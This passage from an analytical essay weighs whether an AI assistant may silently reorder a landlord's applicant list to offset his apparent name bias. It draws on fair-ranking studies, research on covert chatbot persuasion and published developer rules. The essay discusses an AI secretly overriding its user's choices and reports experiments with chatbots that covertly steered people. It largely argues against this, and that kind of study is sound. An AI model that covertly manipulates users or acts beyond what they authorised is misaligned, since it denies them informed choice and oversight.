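Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to ranked lists. In their notation, the committee's rating of someone from the undervalued group is

rating = β × true value

where β is 1 if there is no bias and smaller if the bias is stronger.

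Suppose the man has time for two viewings. He rates two applicants with local names at 0.9 and 0.7, and two with foreign names at 0.64 and 0.48, so he invites both local applicants. If he undervalues foreign applicants by a factor of 0.8, their true values are 0.8 and 0.6. A rule requiring him to invite one foreign applicant would then replace the local applicant at 0.7 with the foreign applicant at 0.8, raising the total value from 1.6 to 1.7. But if his ratings are right, that foreign applicant is worth only 0.64, and the same rule lowers the total to 1.54.

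His choices alone can't show which of these is true, but the assistant can still calculate how likely the bias must be for the rule to pay. If p is the probability of bias, the rule gains 0.10 with probability p and loses 0.06 otherwise, so it pays on average when

0.10p > 0.06(1 − p), or p > 0.375

The rule can therefore be worthwhile even if he is probably not biased. But p depends on both whether names affect his replies and whether any such effect is a bias. The earlier estimate, based on his 10 replies to 30 foreign applicants, put the chance that names affect his replies at 53 percent. If they do, he may prefer local flatmates, in which case his ratings correctly describe what the applicants are worth to him. For p to exceed 0.375, the chance that a real effect is a bias rather than a preference must be more than 0.375 / 0.53, or about 71 percent.

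A bias can also be real but too small to justify the rule. If β is 0.95, the better foreign applicant is worth about 0.67, still less than the local applicant she would replace. With these ratings, the rule helps only if β is below 0.64 / 0.7, or about 0.91.

### When the rule pays in general

The Football League has to adopt its rule before it knows who will apply. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore calculated the rule's average effect over many possible sets of applicants. They assumed that values follow a power law, in which a few people are worth far more than the rest, as with scientists' citation counts:

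Pr(value ≥ t) = t^−(1 + δ)

A smaller δ means that the best people stand out more.

The simplest case is a bias so strong that the committee ranks everyone in the majority above everyone in the minority. With two places, the rule then replaces the second-best majority applicant with the best minority applicant. If the minority is α times as large as the majority, this raises the expected total when

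α > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

If δ is 1, the minority must be at least a quarter as large as the majority. If δ is 0.1, about 7 percent is enough. Reserving half the places for such a small group can make sense because the committee still gets the best majority applicant, and the second best is likely to be far behind.

A less biased committee will often pick outstanding minority applicants without the rule, so those it passes over tend to be less impressive. For two places, equally large groups and δ = 1, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula implies that the rule improves the selection only if the committee rates minority applicants at less than about 54 percent of their true value. Rating them at 80 percent (β = 0.8) would not be a strong enough bias. The rule could have helped in the man's case because he rated the second local applicant and the first foreign one so similarly.

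The result is different when there is a limit to how valuable anyone can be. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that with two places, two equally large groups and enough applicants, the rule then raises the expected total for a wide range of biases, including any β below 1. Flatmates may fit this case better than scientists do, because even a flatmate who pays the rent and washes up can't be a thousand times better than average.

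Celis and colleagues studied longer lists, using a rule that gives each group its proportionate share of places at every point down the list. Suppose 500 local and 500 foreign applicants compete for 100 places, with true values in each group spread evenly from 0 to 1. A chooser with a β of 0.8 rates no foreign applicant above 0.8, so local applicants get practically all the places, and the average value of those chosen is 0.90. Giving each group 50 places raises the average to 0.95. Celis and colleagues prove that for values like these the rule recovers nearly all the value lost to the bias, and that applying it doesn't require knowing β.

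They also ran simulations with scores from an entrance exam for India's institutes of technology, where men's and women's scores had similar but not identical distributions. The rule still helped when the chooser was biased. When the chooser was unbiased, the rule did little harm unless it was very strict.

The rule looks safe in those simulations because an unbiased chooser gave the two groups similar ratings, which left it little to change. The man's assistant has lower ratings for one group but no explanation for them. The ratings would be the same if there were no bias and the 500 foreign applicants' true values ran only from 0 to 0.8. In that case, the best 50 of them would average 0.76, and the rule would lower the overall average from 0.90 to 0.855. Given these two possibilities, the rule raises the expected average only if the probability of bias is more than about 47 percent.

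### What the model leaves out

The model ends when the finalists are chosen, but the man still has to meet them. If the same bias leads him to dismiss the foreign applicant at the door, her viewing is worth nothing to him. Suppose he is certainly biased and would give any local applicant a fair hearing. Replacing the 0.7 local applicant with the 0.8 foreign applicant then helps him only if he gives her a fair hearing more than 87.5 percent of the time (0.7 / 0.8). Celis and colleagues similarly warn that a biased hiring manager can refuse to hire anyone from the disfavored group, whatever the ranking.

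In the model, the bias is also a fixed discount, though real bias might affect only close calls or hurried decisions, or even fade. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers choosers whose bias changes as they repeatedly see how good the candidates are. That change could make the rule more valuable over time. The totals include only the applicants' value to the chooser, not the applicants' own interests or any law that forbids him to choose by name.

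### Changing the order of a list

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn tested a similar rule on real recruiters by changing the order in which they saw candidates. For each search, the system calculates the share of men and women among everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria, then keeps the top of the list close to those shares. If 40 percent of qualified candidates are women, it puts at least one woman in the first three places and at least two in the first five. Otherwise it follows the original scores as far as it can.

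For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the new ranking to a random half of several hundred thousand users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. The worse-represented gender had on average about 77 percent of its due share of the top 100 places under the old ranking and 99 percent under the new one. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly, and LinkedIn adopted the new ranking for all its recruiters.

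This shows that a company can make lists much more representative without recruiters using them less. But Geyik and colleagues don't report who received the messages or got the jobs, so recruiters may have scrolled past the same people as before. LinkedIn applied one policy to all recruiters, so it didn't need to decide which of them were biased.

The result also depends on which applicants the list is meant to represent. Suppose half of the man's 200 applicants have foreign names, but only 60 of the 160 who can move in on the right date do. Applicants with foreign names would get 50 percent of the top places if the list represented all applicants, but 37.5 percent if it represented only those who can meet his move-in date.

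Giving both groups equal places also doesn't guarantee them equal replies. If the top 20 messages include 10 from each group and the man replies at his usual rates, he will answer five local applicants and about three foreign ones. To get equal numbers of replies, the assistant would have to show him 12 foreign applicants and 8 local ones. He would then answer four from each group.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how much the order in which candidates are listed changes people's choices. They recruited 1,079 people to act as employers and showed them real profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. For each of three jobs, participants saw seven men and three women and picked four, in order of preference. Some saw TaskRabbit's own order, with the women mostly near the bottom, and others saw a random order.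 The rest saw a "fair" order from the method LinkedIn used, with the women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Job and choice | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
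| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order greatly increased the number of women participants picked first but had a much smaller effect on who made the final four. Shuffling the list achieved at least half of the increase in first choices, so much of the problem was that TaskRabbit's order ranked women low. An assistant could avoid that without estimating anyone's bias.

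The effect also depended on the profiles. In one set of candidates, the women's records were similar to the men's, but the women came last in TaskRabbit's order. For moving jobs, the fair order raised their share of the four choices from 11.9 to 21.6 percent. In another set, the women had completed far fewer tasks, and their share rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, giving men those weaker records and the same places in the fair order, the men got 23.3 percent. Only about 60 people saw each version, but the difference suggests that some participants preferred men for moving furniture even with the fair order.

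These participants were not hiring anyone for themselves. They also had reason to trust the list, because the researchers had told them an algorithm ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to do the job well. An assistant that silently adjusts a list benefits from the same trust. If the man thinks the first message is the most promising, he may read it more generously than if he knew why it was there.

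### How readily people follow an AI's recommendation

People may follow a language model's recommendations even more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified men of different races for 16 jobs, with recommendations from simulated language models. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HR Dive reports that people with a moderately biased AI matched its bias, whichever group it favoured, and that people with a severely biased one were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

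The recommendations in this experiment introduced a bias rather than correcting one. The participants had little racial preference that could work against the AI's advice, whereas the man seems to have one, like the TaskRabbit participants hiring movers. Still, the experiment suggests that an assistant can easily change whom people choose. If so, correction is more likely to work when the assistant is right about a bias, but it also does more harm when the assistant is wrong.

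### Hiding the name, or showing it later

Hiding the names doesn't require an estimate of β. In the example with two viewings, if the man's low ratings of foreign applicants are due to bias, he would rate the four applicants at their true values once the names were hidden, and pick the 0.9 and the 0.8. The total would be 1.7, the same as under the rule. If the low ratings are due to something in the messages, hiding the names wouldn't change them, and the total would stay at 1.6, whereas the rule would lower it to 1.54.

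The adjustment leaves him worse off if he really cares about the name, or about something he infers from it. He would then pick the foreign applicant because of her message, even though she is worth only 0.64 to him.

Platforms can also delay showing the cue. Airbnb, which arranges short stays in people's homes, announced in 2018 that hosts would see a guest's photo only after accepting the booking. In 2022 it began showing hosts only the initials of guests from Oregon until they accepted the booking. The timing matters because a host who objects to the photo has to cancel a confirmed booking. The man, however, has promised only a viewing, so a name or face he sees later can still affect his decision.

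### Recommending what people ideally want

A correction might also be working even if the man replies to fewer of the messages at the top of his list. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) shows why. The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train models that predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles.

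In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation. Some received the article the models predicted they would most want to read, others the article the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest a random article. The two predictions often agreed, so the main comparison used the 2,504 people for whom they differed.

People were less likely to choose the recommended article when it matched their predicted ideals (40 percent) than when it matched their predicted actual preferences (52 percent), and they enjoyed reading it less. But they rated it higher, on a seven-point scale, for making them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and for being a good use of their time (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

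This is the best evidence here that a system can depart from a person's likely choice and leave that person more satisfied. Although participants in the main experiment had never stated their ideals, the models predicted them well enough to make a difference. But the models learned from people who had rated every article both ways, and the assistant would need similar answers from landlords. Participants in the main experiment also gave their ratings right after reading one article. Someone who has just read personal finance tips may feel better off than someone who has read about a celebrity's paternity scandal, but be no richer a month later.

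Morewedge and colleagues suggest two other ways to move an algorithm from what people want towards what they think they should want. Designers could train it on people's behaviour over a longer period, or on the behaviour of people who choose better, such as safer drivers. Accident records identify safer drivers fairly well, but there is no comparable record of landlords who choose better flatmates.

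### The assistant's own biases

The assistant that corrects the man may have biases too, including some about the applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models consistently prefer résumés they wrote to résumés by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If the man's assistant has the same tendency, an applicant who writes to him in her imperfect second language could lose to one who used the assistant to write the message, even if the names were hidden.

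*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that measuring such biases takes many different probes, including questions that a model rarely encounters. A developer who checks only whether swapping two names changes a ranking could easily miss a model's preference for its own prose.

Other biases concern the user. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played people of different races, genders and political views and made everyday choices, such as whether to fill in a census form online or on paper. Each group had 20 characters with different personalities and backgrounds. The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender or politics, and the groups' choices differed significantly in 506 of them.

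The 63 percent figure isn't an estimate of how many everyday decisions involve a bias, because the researchers were looking for differences and rewrote scenarios up to three times when they found none. But chance can't explain most of the cases. If no real differences existed, one would expect at most about 150 cases, given four attempts per combination and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. When the researchers repeated 306 of the cases with two other models, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 90 percent of the time.

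Agents playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for agents playing white, Black or Asian people. Only a quarter of the agents playing very conservative people filled in the census online, while all the agents in the other political groups did. In almost half the cases, all 20 agents in at least one group made the same choice, despite their different personalities.

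An assistant could make the same kind of mistake when it guesses what its user would endorse. Suppose it knows that one landlord is very conservative and another very liberal, and that both reply less often to applicants with foreign names. If it assumes that the conservative would approve of this and the liberal would be horrified, it will correct only the liberal's list, without knowing what either thinks. The agents in the audit had explicit descriptions of the people they were playing, so the results don't show how often a real assistant would do this.

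People who review such cases may miss the problem. Alexander and colleagues had 500 people compare pairs of cases and pick the one that needed review more urgently. Participants sometimes dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. One objected to a case in which men called a child's caregiver more often than women did, because they believed women are more attentive to children.

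Chatbots may also infer a user's group when the user hasn't mentioned it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods to several popular models of the time. Some requests stated the user's race, and others only hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something people associate with a group. When a request stated that the user was Black, Hispanic or Asian, the models recommended places with more people of that race. Hints had a smaller effect, and the effect was clearer for associations than for dialect.

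Someone who says "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want advice that takes race into account, but someone who mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities may not. Leaving out every clue to race didn't make the advice neutral, because the standard recommendations were close to those for white users. When users asked about the influence of race, the models' answers tended to obscure it.

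That is a serious problem for an assistant that corrects openly. If the man asks whether names affected the order of his messages, a language model may give a plausible but wrong answer. If the ranking program logged each change and where the message would otherwise have been, the log would be better evidence than the model's account.

### Correcting too much

An assistant can also overcorrect by overestimating a bias or by correcting for one that doesn't exist. Suppose it shows the man 12 foreign and 8 local applicants because it expects him to answer four of each. If his past gap was due to timing and he answers half of each group, he will answer six foreign applicants and four local ones, and the assistant will have created the inequality it meant to prevent. The figures from his inbox do not rule this out, since the plausible range for his gap included zero.

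People may already be correcting for their own bias. Sühr and colleagues read 100 of their participants' longer explanations and found that about one in eight had deliberately tried to balance men and women. Some even discriminated in one job and tried to make up for it in another, so an assistant that looked at a single job would misjudge them. In the set where the women had good records, participants who saw TaskRabbit's ranking chose women 41 to 49 percent of the time, although only 30 percent of the candidates were women. The fair ranking still moved women up, which slightly raised the share of women chosen for two of the jobs and slightly lowered it for event staffing.

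The assistant's adjustments can make matters worse if it keeps learning from the man's replies. To put more foreign names in the top 20, it has to go further down its list of foreign applicants, to messages that are less promising on average. He will answer a smaller share of these even if he has no bias. If the assistant takes the lower reply rate as evidence of a stronger bias, it will move up still more foreign names next time, including even weaker messages, and the reply rate will fall further.

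### Users who undo the adjustment

If the assistant tells the man about the adjustment, he can undo it. This option may make him more willing to use the assistant. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose advice from an algorithm over advice from a person 66 percent of the time, although they knew that both were equally accurate on average. The figure rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust the advice they received. But letting them adjust it also made the decisions less accurate.

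Accuracy was easier to define there than it is for the man's list. He might undo the adjustment because he knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that three of the top applicants have already found rooms. He might also undo it because the bias the assistant corrected for makes the new list look wrong to him, or because he dislikes having software change his results. The assistant should obey in every case, but it shouldn't conclude that he endorses the pattern. It could ask why he undid the adjustment, and whether he wants the old order back for this list only or from now on.

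He can also unknowingly undo a silent adjustment by scrolling past the foreign names at the top. The assistant then can't tell whether he is biased against those applicants or whether it has moved up weak messages. It could reduce this confusion by leaving a few randomly chosen messages unadjusted and measuring how often he replies to them. But a typical letting would produce very few such messages, and he wouldn't know he was part of an experiment.

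## Whether an assistant has the authority to adjust a person's choices

Even if an adjusted list would be better for the man, the assistant may have no right to adjust it. An accountant might see that her client would be happier with a cheaper car, but he hired her to do his taxes. The fifth premise is that the assistant has the right to adjust the list on the man's behalf. The usual argument for this premise starts from what he asked for.

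### What he delegated

Suppose he had asked the assistant only to find him good tenants. The argument would then have three premises.

1. He delegated a goal and left the method to the assistant.
2. His bias against foreign names works against that goal.
3. Whoever accepts a goal may offset whatever works against it.

If all three are true, an assistant that corrects the list is simply carrying out his instruction.

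The first premise fits this request better than his original one, to put the most promising messages first. But "good" is vague, and he may never have thought about what he meant by it. If he means tenants who pay on time and stay for the full term, the assistant can look for the best way to meet that standard. If he means tenants he would enjoy living with, his own reactions are part of the standard, and an assistant that overrides them is no longer looking for what he wanted.

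The second premise is weaker than it looks, because ignoring some applicants does the man little harm when he has plenty of others. Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups and he can recognise the best person he considers. The expected quality of the best of n applicants is then n / (n + 1). With 100 local and 100 foreign applicants, ignoring every foreign applicant lowers this from 0.995 to 0.990. With only three applicants from each group, it lowers it from 0.86 to 0.75, a loss more than 20 times as large.

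When 200 people compete for one room, a landlord's wish for good tenants gives the assistant hardly any reason to correct the list. The bias mostly harms the applicants, whose claims do not depend on his instructions. His belief that names do not matter is a better reason, since the bias conflicts with it however many people apply. But he didn't mention that belief when he asked for good tenants, so an assistant that relies on it goes beyond his instructions.

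The third premise is false as it stands. Someone who asks an assistant to help him save money may be sending his brother €200 a month. Cancelling the transfer would serve the goal, but almost nobody would call it carrying out the instruction, because people have many goals and mention only the one they want help with. A more careful premise would allow only methods that the person would expect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and his colleagues, includes this limit in its definition of an assistant, which plans and carries out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. A landlord would expect an assistant to sort messages by moving date, but probably not to reorder them to correct for a bias it attributes to him.

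A defender of correction can reply that the assistant is only repairing its own work. The man never told it to learn from his past replies or to use names, so the assistant's ranking method put the bias in the list. This is a good reply, but it mainly supports ranking without names or anything that stands in for them. Moving foreign names up to offset bias in his future replies goes further and depends on a prediction about him.

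### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar question: whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as her constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for what she thinks is best even if they disagree. Edmund Burke defended trustees in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion.

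*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. An assistant that copies the man's past replies is a delegate, and one that picks the tenants it thinks are best for him is a trustee. An assistant that corrects his bias is somewhere in between, because it departs from his behaviour but is supposed to follow his own standard. Where it doesn't know his standard, it has to rely on something else.

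Fulay and colleagues tested what language models fill it with. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then asked four models how each voter should or would vote on various policies. As a delegate, the model simply predicted the vote. As a trustee, it estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after voting yes or no, in each of six five-year periods. With u₀ to u₅ for these scores, the total for each option was

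U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the vote went to the option with the higher total. Half of the trustee prompts used a simpler version, with one short-term and one long-term score.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that over six periods, voting yes scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and voting no scores 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50. If α is 0, only the first period counts and voting no wins, 60 to 40. If α is 1, all six periods count equally and voting yes wins, 360 to 315. The voter's "best interest" therefore depends on α, which the voter did not choose.

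On policies where experts largely agree, trustee votes that weighted the long term heavily were usually closer to the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. On contested policies, these votes moved towards the model's default, which is how it voted when it wasn't representing a particular voter. The table shows the percentage of votes on contested policies that matched the default.

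| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
| Republican voters | 19 | 62 |
| Independent voters | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic voters | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

The improvement and the bias may be the same effect. All four models' defaults matched the experts' view wherever experts agreed, so a model that merely drifted towards its own default would look wiser on those policies and more biased on the rest. The drift was hard to predict for any one policy. For example, on whether race and gender may be considered in hiring and admissions to increase diversity, agreement with the default rose from 56 to 95 percent for GPT-4o mini but fell from 57 to 26 percent for Claude Haiku.

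These are old models, and nobody can check whether a trustee's vote would have been good for an imaginary voter. But the experiment illustrates a serious risk for the man. An assistant's estimate of what he would endorse on reflection may really be the model's default, and the people whose views differ most from that default would see the largest changes. Fulay and colleagues think an AI system may sometimes act as a trustee, but that users should know when it does.

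### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices without their consent and for their own good. John Stuart Mill, who opposed it, described an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross a bridge that we know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. The landlord does not want names to determine whom he answers, so perhaps the assistant may likewise intervene.

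But Mill's exception is narrow. When there is only a risk that the bridge will collapse, he thought we should warn the man and let him decide. By the earlier estimate, there is only about a 53 percent chance that names affect the landlord's replies at all. The assistant also has plenty of time to tell the landlord. Mill's argument therefore supports telling him about the pattern rather than correcting it for him.

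Another defence is that reordering the landlord's messages doesn't stop him from doing anything, since all 200 are still in his inbox. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges" this way, arguing that a cafeteria may put the fruit first as long as anyone can still take the cake. But someone in a cafeteria can see the cake, whereas if the landlord reads only the top 20 messages, he will not see the one that the adjustment pushed down to 21st place, and he has no reason to look for it.

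The assistant's defenders could instead say that the correction is for the applicants' benefit, in which case it isn't paternalistic. That may be a good reason to make it, but the assistant would then need authority from somewhere other than the man's instructions.

### What he loses if nobody tells him

Silent correction also takes away a chance for the man to learn about himself. Suppose the assistant adjusts his lists for five years and he ends up answering equal shares of both groups. If he looks back at his replies, he will find good evidence that names do not matter to him, even though the assistant's adjustments produced the equal shares. He might then join a hiring panel at work, where no assistant sorts the applications, and trust his own fairness more than he should.

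People don't have to learn from every task they hand over, though. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave, accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want a lesson in how to write it. The man might feel the same way about letting a room, but he can decline the lesson only if he knows there is one.

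An assistant can also insult him by being wrong. Hiding its suspicion spares him the insult unless he finds out, but it also keeps him from correcting the mistake. He might discover two years later that software had been treating him as prejudiced based on 30 messages, when the real explanation was that those applicants had written late. If the assistant had told him at the time, he could have cleared this up in a minute.

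The insult is worse if the assistant suspects the landlord partly because of what other landlords do. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models may categorise people without their consent, for instance by making assumptions based on where they live. If an assistant decides that a landlord is probably biased because landlords in his district often are, it is judging him by his group, which is what it suspects him of doing to his applicants.

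The assistant can be open with him without accusing him of anything. It can give him his two reply rates and add that the dates might explain the difference. He can dispute that without having to defend his character.

### One provider and a million landlords

If the man's sister secretly rearranged his messages, her mistakes would affect one flat. A provider that builds a correction into its assistant makes the same choice for every landlord who uses it. Suppose a million landlords use it and 17 percent of them favour local names, as in the earlier example. If the provider assumed every user was biased and corrected every list, it would misjudge 830,000 people, all in the same direction.

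The provider would also decide which tendencies count as biases. It might correct for names but leave alone a preference for non-smokers or people under 40. Kirk and colleagues observed in 2024 that a few developers and researchers usually set such norms, and that the feedback used in training typically came from fewer than 100 people. They add that one user may want what another calls a bias.

Reproducing past replies would also mean that one company was deciding for a million landlords. In 170,000 inboxes that are now moderately uneven, people with foreign names could end up hardly ever reaching the top 20.

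So the number of people affected is a reason to prefer methods that depend less on the provider's opinion of each user, not a reason to prefer reproducing users' biases. Listing messages in order of arrival requires no such opinion. Hiding every applicant's name does express a value, but the provider doesn't have to guess which landlords are prejudiced. The provider could also show each landlord two orderings of the applicants and let him choose.

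### The developers' published rules

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider both what users request and why. A user who wants help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By analogy, an assistant that finds a bias while sorting messages should mention it and leave the decision to the user. The analogy is imperfect because landlords may not agree on what counts as a bias the way programmers usually agree on what counts as a bug. That disagreement seems a further reason to mention a bias before correcting it.

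Other parts of the constitution count against silent correction. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own "life and purview", avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution describes manipulation as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful, and it treats any influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

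A defender of correction could point out that the constitution also asks Claude to give weight to users' deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. Choosing a tenant also affects other people, so it is not entirely within the man's own purview. The rules therefore don't settle every case, but they favour asking the user when the assistant can.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied a revision on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. This gives some support to an assistant that looks beyond the words "good tenants". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Spec also includes guidance on using memories and past conversations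 to work out what people intend and prefer.

But one of the five values is human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty, including honesty about what the model does. An assistant that secretly evens out the man's replies might be faithful to his intentions, but it doesn't improve his understanding. Telling him about the pattern serves all three values.

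OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously, because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Under this rule, an assistant does not have the authority to adjust the man's list merely because society would be better with less discrimination. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, says models should not steer users with an agenda but should give critical feedback when appropriate. An assistant could therefore report the pattern to the man as critical feedback, but silently offsetting it would be closer to steering.

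The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, doubts that the revised Spec helps much with difficult cases. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the answer isn't obvious. A landlord who sincerely believes one thing and does another is one such difficult case.

Published rules are also only weak evidence of what an assistant will do. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Users may not know the rules either. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes the criticism that if Anthropic considers the document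 inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version. People who have never read the rules can't be said to have agreed to them by using the assistant.

Gabriel and colleagues propose a broader standard, under which an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of four parties (the assistant itself, its user, its developer or society) at another's expense. An assistant that silently corrects a user's bias could favour the developer's values over the user's, while one that reproduces the bias could favour the user over his applicants. The standard makes it harder to overlook any party, but people can still disagree about when favouring one becomes undue.

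### The publicity test

An adjustment passes the publicity test if it could be made openly. Immanuel Kant proposed an early version in 1795, arguing that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. Thaler and Sunstein apply a similar principle to nudges, arguing that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

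Adjusting the man's list raises two separate questions: would the adjustment still work if he knew about it, and would he accept it? Hiding names should still work if he knew, because he can't react to names he can't see. Moving messages up would work less well, since part of its effect comes from his trust in the order.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether disclosure reduces an AI's influence. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label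 alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

About half of the influence remained. The label made no difference, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Labelling the man's list only "sorted by AI" would be equally useless. The assistant would have to tell him that it moved up messages from applicants with foreign names, and why.

People who saw the instructions also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They were judging a political campaign that had tried to hide its purpose, so the man might be more forgiving of an assistant that was trying to help him. But the result suggests that people can lose goodwill toward whoever influenced them, even when the influence still partly works after they learn about it.

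The test has limits. A surprise party would fail it, because announcing the party would spoil the surprise, yet most guests of honour are glad that nobody told them. A provider could also pass too easily by writing in its terms of service that it "may adjust results for fairness". Few people would read that, and nobody could use it to work out what happened to their list. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure can mislead because the organisation chooses what to report, and they argue for binding disclosures that can be audited.

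The test creates a dilemma for silent correction. If the man would accept the adjustment, the assistant loses little by telling him, and if he would not, it is hard to see how he could have authorised it. A defender of silent correction might reply that the man would refuse at first out of embarrassment but change his mind within a week. That is possible, but the assistant could then ask him again after a week.

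### Covert and open influence

Some people might defend silent correction by arguing that covert influence is weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

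This doesn't show that a covert adjustment to a list would be weak. The chatbot was trying to change people's opinions on an economic policy, and could do so only when they raised the subject. The man's assistant would not need to change his mind, because it controls which messages he sees first, and he looks at the list every time he rents out the room. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people often followed an AI's biased recommendations closely. And if covert influence were negligible, a silent correction would hardly help the applicants, so there would be little reason to make it.

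The experiment is more relevant to an assistant that wants to change the man's habits. It suggests that an open conversation about his replies would work better than dropping hints for two months. But the effect may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of openly persuasive AI conversations on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 when researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In a separate study of charitable giving, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. If the man lets his room once a year, the assistant should probably raise the subject each time.

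### How much consent each correction needs

The man could consent to a correction in several ways. The table lists four forms of correction, from most consent to least.

| Form of correction | What he has agreed to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | A general rule, given in advance | He may not have foreseen this case |
| One-off permission | This change to this list | He has to decide each time |
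| Announced default with an opt-out | Nothing, but he knows and can undo it | He may not have read the notice |
| Silent correction | Nothing | He cannot object |

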